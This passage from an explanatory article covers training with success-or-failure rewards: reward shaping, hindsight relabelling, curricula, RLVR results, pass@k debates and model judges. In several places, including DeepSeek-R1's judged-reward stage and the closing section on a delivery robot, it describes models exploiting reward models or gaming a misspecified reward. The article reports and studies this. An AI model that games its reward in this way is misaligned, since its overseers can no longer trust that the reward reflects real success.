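| 1% | 0.08 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% | 99.9% |
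| 50% | 1 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 7.7% | 47% |

Larger groups of attempts are more likely to contain both successes and failures, but they don't reduce the average number of attempts needed for each success, which is still 100 at a success rate of 1 per cent.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes two training runs in which success was rare or absent. In an early run, the reward stayed at 0 for 156 steps because the model never solved the task. In the other, a 32-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each competition mathematics problem, and about 70 per cent of the steps produced only failures. Verma had already drafted the order to stop that run when a closer look showed that the reward averaged 0.48 on the remaining steps, so the model was learning, but only from a minority of its attempts.

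A reward of 0 can result from a limit on answer length rather than the difficulty of the task. Verma also trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer, so every attempt failed. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reward eventually reached 2.96 out of about 3.

Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks what they look for in a task. Several wanted the model to succeed at least 2 to 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has about a 73 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. One founder added that a task with no successes may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. Unsuitable tasks are expensive because training uses about $2,400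 of computing per task, according to an estimate by the company Mechanize that Barber and Denain cite.

### Adding rewards along the way

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards for progress towards the goal, but careless shaping can change the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

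Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets 40 metres closer during one part of each lap and 40 metres further away during the other. Each lap therefore earns 40, and the agent can ride any number of laps.

The remedy is to charge for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer assign a potential Φ(s) to every state and add

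F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for a step from s to s′. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, the bicycle earns 40 on one part of the lap and loses 40 on the other.

To see why this never changes the best policy, start from the Bellman equation for the optimal action values:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

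Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward R + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The optimal action values of the shaped task are therefore

Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

In each state, shaping lowers the values of all actions by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Without discounting, the potential must be 0 once the attempt is over. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, adds that the same relation holds for every fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original one. The paper also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

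The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*. The optimal value of every state in the shaped task is then V* − V* = 0, and the expected shaped reward for an action is

E[R + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

This is the action's advantage under the optimal policy, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. The agent can therefore choose the best action from the next reward alone, without looking further ahead. For the delivery robot, without discounting, V* is 0.8 both at the start and at the halfway point. The first step of the safe route earns 0 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the shortcut earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average.

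But a designer who knows V* has already solved the problem. For the lock, V* is 1 while every lever so far is right and 0 after the first mistake, so the designer would need to know the combination. In practice, designers use rough estimates. In one of Ng and colleagues' grid worlds, each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, and each step gives a reward of −1. They estimate V* as minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. According to *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), well-chosen potentials of this kind made training in grid worlds much more efficient, but they depend on outside knowledge of the task.

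Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with such rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose value estimates start at Φ(s) instead of 0. This kind of shaping therefore gives the agent a first guess at the values. A bad guess leaves the best policy unchanged but can slow learning and waste exploration (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

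### Partial credit for failed answers

Potential-based shaping does not help a method that compares only the total rewards of whole answers. Without discounting, the shaping rewards in an answer add up to −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, because the later potentials cancel. All answers to a question start from the same state, so they receive the same extra amount, and subtracting the group average removes it.

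To distinguish between eight failed answers, the designer has to give them different total rewards. This changes how the reward ranks policies and may change which policy is best. Verma warns about a separate reward for presenting the answer in the required format. A model that can't solve the problems can still learn the format, so this reward rises to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. Verma's solution is to reward the format only when the answer is correct. A model then can't get reward for format alone, but one with no correct answers again gets no reward.

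*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a similar compromise for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in checker for proofs of correctness. A program that compiled but failed the proof check received partial credit. The model could learn from this reward, but according to the paper, a rising average reward does not by itself show that the model has got better at writing programs that pass.

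### Relabelling failures as successes

An agent can learn from a failed attempt at one goal by treating it as a successful attempt at another. For example, a robot that sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall has found a way to the hall. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to train agents whose value function takes the goal as an input. After each attempt, the program stores every step twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal the agent did reach, such as the final state. It recalculates the rewards in the second copy for the new goal, so that copy counts as a success.

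The relabelled record is valid because the goal affects only the agent's choices, not how the environment responds. The agent must learn off-policy, since it might have acted differently if it had been pursuing the second goal. The designer must also supply a rule that takes any state and finds a goal which that state satisfies.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on a puzzle much like the lock. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent has n steps to produce a randomly chosen target row. The reward is −1 on every step until the row matches. Suppose the agent starts at 0000, aims for 1011 and ends at 0101. Every step earns −1 for the original target, but if the attempt is relabelled with 0101 as the target, the last flip counts as a success. After many such examples, the agent can learn to flip a bit that differs from whatever target it is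 given. A deep Q-network, a standard method that learns action values with a neural network, solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits without relabelling and for up to 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ possible settings, with it.

The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks:

- pushing a box to a target position on a table;
- hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of the arm's reach;
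- lifting a box to a target position in the air.

The standard learning method failed on all three tasks, though it made some progress on sliding when the researchers added a bonus for rarely visited states, a common way to encourage exploration. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly. Relabelling worked best with four or eight replacement goals for each step, chosen from positions that the object reached later in the same attempt. On a physical arm, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with noise in the observed positions.

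Rewards based on the distance between the object and its target did not work on any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. The theorem about potentials concerns rewards that a designer adds to the original one, but here the distance reward replaced the success-or-failure reward, so the result does not contradict the theorem. Some agents learned not to touch the box. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the distance reward discouraged exploration by penalizing clumsy pushes in the wrong direction.

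The lifting task shows the limits of relabelling. Half of the training attempts began with the box already in the gripper, because the researchers could not train the arm otherwise. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out these starts, and hindsight replay alone then always failed at lifting. This is probably because an arm that never grips the box never raises it, so none of its failures can be relabelled as examples of lifting. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the special starts were unnecessary if some targets were on the table and others in the air.

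*Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) extended relabelling to methods that adjust the policy directly. In its comparison, the deep Q-network without relabelling could not learn the bit puzzle even with 8 bits, which suggests that the limit of 13 depends on the settings. Later work, such as *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), used relabelling for robots. The contrastive methods that Wang and colleagues scaled up to 1,024 layers also learn from whatever states an attempt reached.

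Relabelling is harder to apply to mathematics. A wrong answer may be correct for some other problem, but usually nobody wants to solve that problem, and the reasoning would not fit it.

### Demonstrations and easier starting points

A teacher who knows the lock's combination can make it easy to learn. The teacher first sets 19 levers correctly and leaves only the last one to the agent, which needs two attempts on average. Then the teacher sets 18, and so on, so the agent has only one new lever to learn at each stage. If the agent remembers what it has learned, it can open the whole lock after about 40 attempts instead of a million.

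*POPE* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It adds the beginning of a solution, for example one written by a person, to a hard problem and tells the model to build on it. Some of these guided attempts succeed, so the model gets a reward to learn from. The model trains only on what it writes after the borrowed text. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues instead put worked examples in the prompt, often at first and then gradually reducing the frequency to zero, so that the model ends up working without help. They report higher success rates with two families of models on five reasoning tasks.

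Both methods need somebody to supply solutions or examples, whereas a curriculum needs only easier problems. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) compared changes to the method with changes to the data on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for varied answers or better credit assignment all failed. When easier examples were added to the training set, the model eventually solved the original task with the same algorithm. The result comes from a single artificial task, and the researchers wrote their own versions of several of the failed methods because no official code was available.

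Barber and Denain's interviewees also recommended using tasks of varied difficulty. One suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent, because those at 0 per cent often become learnable after some training on the others. Once the success rate on a task reaches about 70 per cent, the developer can replace it with a harder one.

Pre-training on large amounts of text has a similar effect to improving the odds on each lever. A model that already makes sensible choices at most steps will occasionally complete a long solution by chance, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. Verma advises training the model to imitate worked solutions first, and starting reinforcement learning only on tasks it sometimes solves.

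### Problems that the model almost never solves

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how a problem goes from unsolved to solved, counting it as solved if at least one of 64 attempts succeeded. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on the same 1,024 problems for ten updates, with eight attempts per problem at each update. They then resumed training twice from the point where first solutions were most common, changing only the random choices in the model's answers.

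In one continuation, 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, but 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the other, about 118 became solved and about 103 became unsolved. Many of these changes may have been luck. If a model has a constant 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, it will succeed at least once in 64 attempts only 47 per cent of the time, so the problem can switch between solved and unsolved without any learning. The gains were clearer on Math-Beyond, a separate set of test problems. In the first continuation, the model solved 12 of 134 previously unsolved problems and failed on about 5 that it had previously solved.

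Zhu and colleagues also found that when a model failed on a problem it would soon solve, it tended to be less certain of its next token near the beginning of the answer than in other failures. Their method, NAPO, uses this in groups that contain only failures. It ranks the answers by how uncertain the model was in the first fifth compared with the whole answer, and penalises those with the most early uncertainty most strongly. The reasoning is that the model's behaviour is easiest to change where several continuations are still likely. NAPO raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 10.0 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and by 6.6 points on the 2025 AIME. Each year's test set has 30 problems from two exams, so the gains amount to about three problems for 2024 and two for 2025.

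Although this seems to conflict with Prakash and Buvanesh's finding that changes to the algorithm do not help, the two studies concern different situations. In the graph-search task, the model never succeeded, whereas Zhu and colleagues' model solved many of its other problems and could apply what it learned from them to the hard ones.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) instead reformulates hard problems to suit the model's current ability. Up to 18.9 per cent of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1 to 4 per cent for earlier methods. The figures for earlier methods come from other papers, so the comparison is only approximate.

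Training can also help with hard problems that the model has never practised. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports on a 27-billion-parameter model that translates program descriptions into precise specifications. On a test set of about 300 problems, the version trained only by imitation solved 85.7 per cent within 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3 per cent within 256 attempts and 88.2 per cent within eight. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version did not, and missed one that the earlier version had solved. The earlier version may still have had some chance of solving those 33, since a model that succeeds on 1 per cent of its attempts would fail 256 times in a row about 8 per cent of the time.

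## How far have success-or-failure rewards carried language models?

Most of the language-model experiments described so far used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. The training method is usually GRPO or a variant. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls RLVR the standard way to get long chains of reasoning from a model, but notes that it is limited to tasks with a reliable check, such as mathematics and competitive programming.

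### What the verifier checks

In mathematics, the verifier usually compares the model's final answer with a stored one. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation. Lucky guesses are more likely when there are fewer possible answers. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 2 for a yes-or-no question.

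For code, the verifier runs the program on a set of test cases. A program is unlikely to pass them all by luck, but one that passes can still fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

A formal proof gets the strictest check, because the proof checker examines every step. The remaining risk is that someone translated the theorem into formal language incorrectly, in which case the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

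In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says that the results without a formal version could contain errors. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, a reader only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim; otherwise, an expert has to check the whole argument. The manuscripts do not show how much of the model's ability came from RLVR, so they are not evidence about it.

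### DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented success of RLVR is DeepSeek-R1, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a model that had only learned to predict text. They skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

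DeepSeek's models received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. They received a second, equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these problems because they had seen language models exploit such reward models in long training runs.

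The model trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised the score to 86.7 per cent. The model also learned to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Performance jumped when the researchers doubled the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training.

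The developers wanted readable reasoning as well as correct answers, but R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final R1, Guo and colleagues had the model imitate several thousand examples written in a conversational style before further reinforcement learning. They also added a reward for the share of words in the right language, although it slightly lowered performance. The final model scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, so the extra stages affected its mathematical ability far less than its usefulness.

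### Results in 2026

Developers of the strongest closed models have not published enough about their training to show how much success-or-failure rewards contributed. The clearest evidence from 2026 therefore comes from smaller open models, such as the specification-writing model from *AuXSpec* described in the previous section.

*Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems into chains, so that the model needs the answer to one problem to solve the next. The researchers trained models on chains of two problems, tested them on chains of three, and compared the results with those of models trained on the original single problems. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts, in per cent.

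| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

Such gains can look larger than the underlying change. If the three links were equally hard and independent, the smallest model would need to raise its success rate on each link from about 74 to 89 per cent to raise its overall success rate from 40 to 69 per cent.

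### One attempt or many attempts

An average score can rise in two ways. The model may learn to solve new problems, or it may become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To separate the two, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@1 is the ordinary average score. With a large k, pass@k indicates how many problems are within the model's reach.

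Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for a user who wants one answer, but the base model is better if the user has a verifier and can run 16 attempts.

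In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing base models from several families with versions trained by RLVR. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The researchers found similar patterns in programming and in questions about images.

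They concluded that RLVR makes good answers more frequent but does not give the model new ways of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve almost every problem that a trained model could. The trained model's answers were also about as predictable to the base model, word by word, as the more predictable of the base model's own answers. This second test used only two problems, and it doesn't show that the base model would often produce such answers, since a text can be plausible at each word and still be very unlikely as a whole.

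Guessing could produce correct answers at a large k, since a program that picked random numbers would solve about 23 per cent of AIME problems within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school problems, the base model gave at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model did so for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of these successes, and it can hardly explain the similar results in programming.

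The effect persisted across six training algorithms. Increasing the attempts per question during training from 8 to 32 reduced it only slightly, and making the trained model's answers more random did not close the gap. However, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, which could supply methods it lacked, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

### Does the training create ability?

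*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), one reply to Yue and colleagues, proposes a stricter version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. The paper concludes that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning, even though the reward checks only the answer.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k often falls but dispute what this means. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, they argue that most training effort goes into problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem in one of every eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1, so further training cannot raise it. But the training still narrows the range of answers, so the model can lose its rare successes on other problems.

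Their experiment supports this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 epochs on the same problems. On two difficult benchmarks, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the fifth and twentieth epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable.

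When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This training has no correct answers to reinforce, so it can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. The result shows that the reward doesn't have to lower pass@256. It is weaker evidence that the model gained new abilities, because a base model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still have a small chance of solving it.

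A puzzle experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) is harder to explain by rare successes. The base model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 other puzzles of the same kind, it solved all 100. Any chance the base model had of solving such puzzles was too small to matter in practice.

The model may still have had each of the necessary skills separately. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length, as with the 20 levers of the lock. If a model's success rate on each of 20 steps rises from 75 to 90 per cent, pass@256 rises from about 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, even though the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

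Several studies of how models combine skills fit this explanation. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills if they had first learned the individual skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, the number puzzle that Verma also used. It represents each solution as a tree that shows which numbers the model combined first. The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and used trees that had not occurred in training. They learned balanced trees, which split the work into similar halves, before long one-sided ones.

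Missing knowledge is a more serious obstacle. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Qin and colleagues, who divided mathematical problem solving into planning, execution and verification. They found that reinforcement learning mainly improved execution on problems the models already knew how to solve, while weak planning limited them on unfamiliar problems. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), Foster and colleagues showed theoretically in 2025 that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already gives the desired answers enough probability.

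A small amount of outside help can overcome this obstacle. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, and the model imitated these before practising with success-or-failure rewards. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Part of the gain comes from the teacher, so the result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that a teacher can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

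Together, the experiments suggest that RLVR can train a model to produce whole solutions that the base model would almost never find, as long as the base model can already produce most of the parts. Standard training often also makes the model lose some rare solutions. Whether producing the new solutions counts as a new ability depends on whether ability means what a model can do in a few hundred attempts or what it could do with unlimited attempts.

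### Why training can settle on a few answers

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) traces the loss of variety to the reward. A success-or-failure reward gives every correct answer 1, so a model that always gives the same correct answer has the same expected reward as one that varies between a hundred correct answers. The reward alone therefore does not favor keeping more than one.

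Many training methods include a penalty for moving away from the base model, which can break this tie. The model then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π, a),

where π is the trained model, a is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from a:

KL(π, a) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/a(y)],

where the sum runs over all answers y.

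Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, the first three of them correct. The table below gives each answer's probability, in per cent, for the base model and four candidates.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 22 | 18 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Filtered model | 20 | 44 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Single answer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
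| Broad | 18.6 | 40.9 | 33.5 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.93 |
| Narrow | 5 | 5 | 88 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

The filtered model is the base model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers kept in the same proportions. Dymetman proves that no other model that is always correct is as close to the base model. The penalty is therefore smaller for the filtered model than for the single answer. These probabilities give the following scores.

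| Model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.999 |
| Single answer | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.998 |
| Broad | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.930 |
| Narrow | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.979 |

The filtered model has the highest score in every column, so the penalty would preserve variety if training could reach that model. Dymetman argues that training usually can't. Matching the filtered model is much harder than memorising one correct answer, because a language model chooses one token at a time and would have to adjust its probabilities at every point so that whole answers come out in the right proportions. Earlier research had proved that, for some verifiers, no model of this kind can do so.

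Without the filtered model, the best choice depends on β. The broad model is close to the filtered one but makes slightly more mistakes than the narrow model. It scores highest at β = 0.1. Lowering β weakens the penalty, so a small gain in accuracy can outweigh a large loss of variety. The narrow model scores higher than the broad one when β falls below about 0.064, and at β = 0.001 even the single answer scores higher than both.

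Dymetman also trained a simple model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. At β = 0.2, it put 97 per cent of its probability on the three of the nine correct sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on just one sequence.

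The objective doesn't require this last step, because a model that used all three repeated sequences could also be correct every time while staying closer to the base model, and would therefore score higher. The final collapse therefore comes from the search process used in training, which Dymetman lists as a separate problem. He presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a proof that collapse must occur.

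In practice, the penalty is often weak or absent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used a weight of 0.001, although its rescaled rewards make comparison with the table inexact. The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty only slowed the model's departure from its starting point. Yue and colleagues found that adding a penalty with the same weight left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

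A model that always gives the same correct answer to a problem still has a pass@k of 1 on that problem. Its pass@k can fall on other problems if it also stops using the methods they require. For example, if the chance of trying the right method for another problem falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and that method always works, pass@256 falls from nearly 100 per cent to about 23 per cent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves, because training can make the model settle on a wrong approach before it has sampled a correct one.

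One remedy is MaxRL, the method mentioned earlier that maximises log p. This objective can be written as

log p = −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k,

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail, so the objective combines pass@k for every k. Raising p from 1 to 2 per cent adds 0.69 to log p, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent adds only 0.02. Under the ordinary objective, both improvements count equally.

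Ramasubramanian and colleagues used TailRL, their version for graded scores, to train the program-rewriting model described earlier. The best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original program, whereas models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying their input. The log p objective shifts effort towards hard problems, but it still depends only on the chance of success, so it does not make a model prefer several correct answers to one.

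### Guessing and admitting ignorance

A success-or-failure reward also never favours "I don't know" over a guess. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right does better on average. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of grading, which most benchmarks use, is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence.

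The designer can change this by charging for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is then worth

p − c(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make the model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the designer sets c = t/(1 − t).

| Answer only if confidence exceeds | Cost of a wrong answer |
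|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

With a threshold of 75 per cent, for example, an answer that has a 60 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. If the chance is 80 per cent, the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the model should answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, so that the model can take the penalty for a mistake into account.

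The same preferences also fit a reward between 0 and 1, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. A designer could even keep a success-or-failure reward by using the method of random labels, counting each "I don't know" as a success with probability t. The incentive to guess therefore comes from always counting "I don't know" as a failure, and a designer can avoid it while still using rewards of 0 or 1.

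A penalty can also stop a model from learning. If a model is right 30 per cent of the time on every problem and the threshold is 75 per cent, answering earns an average reward of −1.8. The quickest way to increase the reward is to abstain every time, but then the model never produces the successes it could learn from. It therefore seems safer to introduce the penalty after the model has become reasonably accurate.

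Damani and colleagues tested a reward that avoids choosing a threshold, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer together with a probability q that the answer is right. With Y = 1 for a correct answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

Y − (q − Y)².

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The model therefore does best by honestly reporting its chance of being right, q = p. Its average reward is then p², which rises with p, so it should still choose the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a model that reports 60 per cent earns 0.36 on average, and one that claims 90 per cent earns 0.27. Damani and colleagues found that this reward made the stated probabilities much more accurate without lowering the share of correct answers, including on kinds of questions absent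 from the training data. Ordinary success-or-failure training had made the stated probabilities less accurate.

### Tasks without an exact check

Nobody can write a short program that decides whether an essay is good or whether medical advice is sound. A common substitute is a model judge, a language model that reads an answer and scores it or picks the better of two. Developers can use the judge's verdicts directly as rewards or use them to train a separate reward model.

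A rubric divides the judgement into separate items. For a question about chest pain, it might give five points for telling the person to call an ambulance, two for naming the warning signs and one for plain language. A judge marks each item, and an answer that meets the first and third gets six points out of eight, or 0.75. Each item is easier to judge than overall quality, but good advice that the rubric doesn't mention earns no points. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues reported that training on such rubrics gave better results on medical questions than training on a judge's single overall score.

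Judges make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of good answers and 20 per cent of bad ones. A model that gives good answers with probability p then has an expected reward of

0.2 + 0.7p.

If these errors are random, the better model still gets the higher reward. But the difference between the two models' rewards shrinks to 70 per cent of its true size, so telling them apart takes roughly twice as many attempts. The next section covers errors that a model can learn to exploit.

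A judge model helped in the final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, but using it required precautions. Guo and colleagues had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers. They asked for each verdict four times with the order of the answers randomised, because judges can favour whichever comes first, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also kept the overall lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar. They then trained a reward model for helpfulness on the 66,000 remaining pairs. They used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with it led to reward hacking.

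The next table compares scores before and after two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage focused on reasoning, and the second added the judged rewards.

| Benchmark | Before first stage | After first stage | Before second stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
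| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

In the first stage, success in checkable fields carried over unevenly. Scores also rose on science and factual questions, which have right answers. On the two benchmarks of general requests, where a model judge decides which answer is better, one score rose by 5.7 points and the other fell by 3.8. Guo and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning had a limited effect on how well answers matched users' preferences.

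In the second stage, scores on the two judged benchmarks rose by about 25 and 17 points, while scores in mathematics and programming hardly changed. These gains may overstate the improvement people would notice, because DeepSeek-V3 compared the training pairs using a prompt in the format of Arena-Hard, which made the training reward resemble one of the tests.

For tasks such as writing, Guo and colleagues relied mainly on examples prepared by people and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. They say that extending pure reinforcement learning to tasks without a reliable verifier is an open problem. *Escaping the Verifier* proposes learning to reason from expert demonstrations instead, which still requires people who can do the task well but doesn't require a program to check the results.

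## What goes wrong when the reward is the only statement of the objective?

The delivery robot earns a high reward for throwing parcels at its doorstep sensor because the reward leaves out the condition of the parcel. This omission is reward misspecification, and it exists before the robot has learned anything. The robot is reward hacking when it exploits the omission by throwing every parcel.

Even with a perfect verifier, a system can learn the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose an inspector checks every practice delivery, but all the practice addresses have red doors. A robot that has learned to take parcels to red doors earns the full reward in training but later delivers to the wrong houses.

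### The price of a crash

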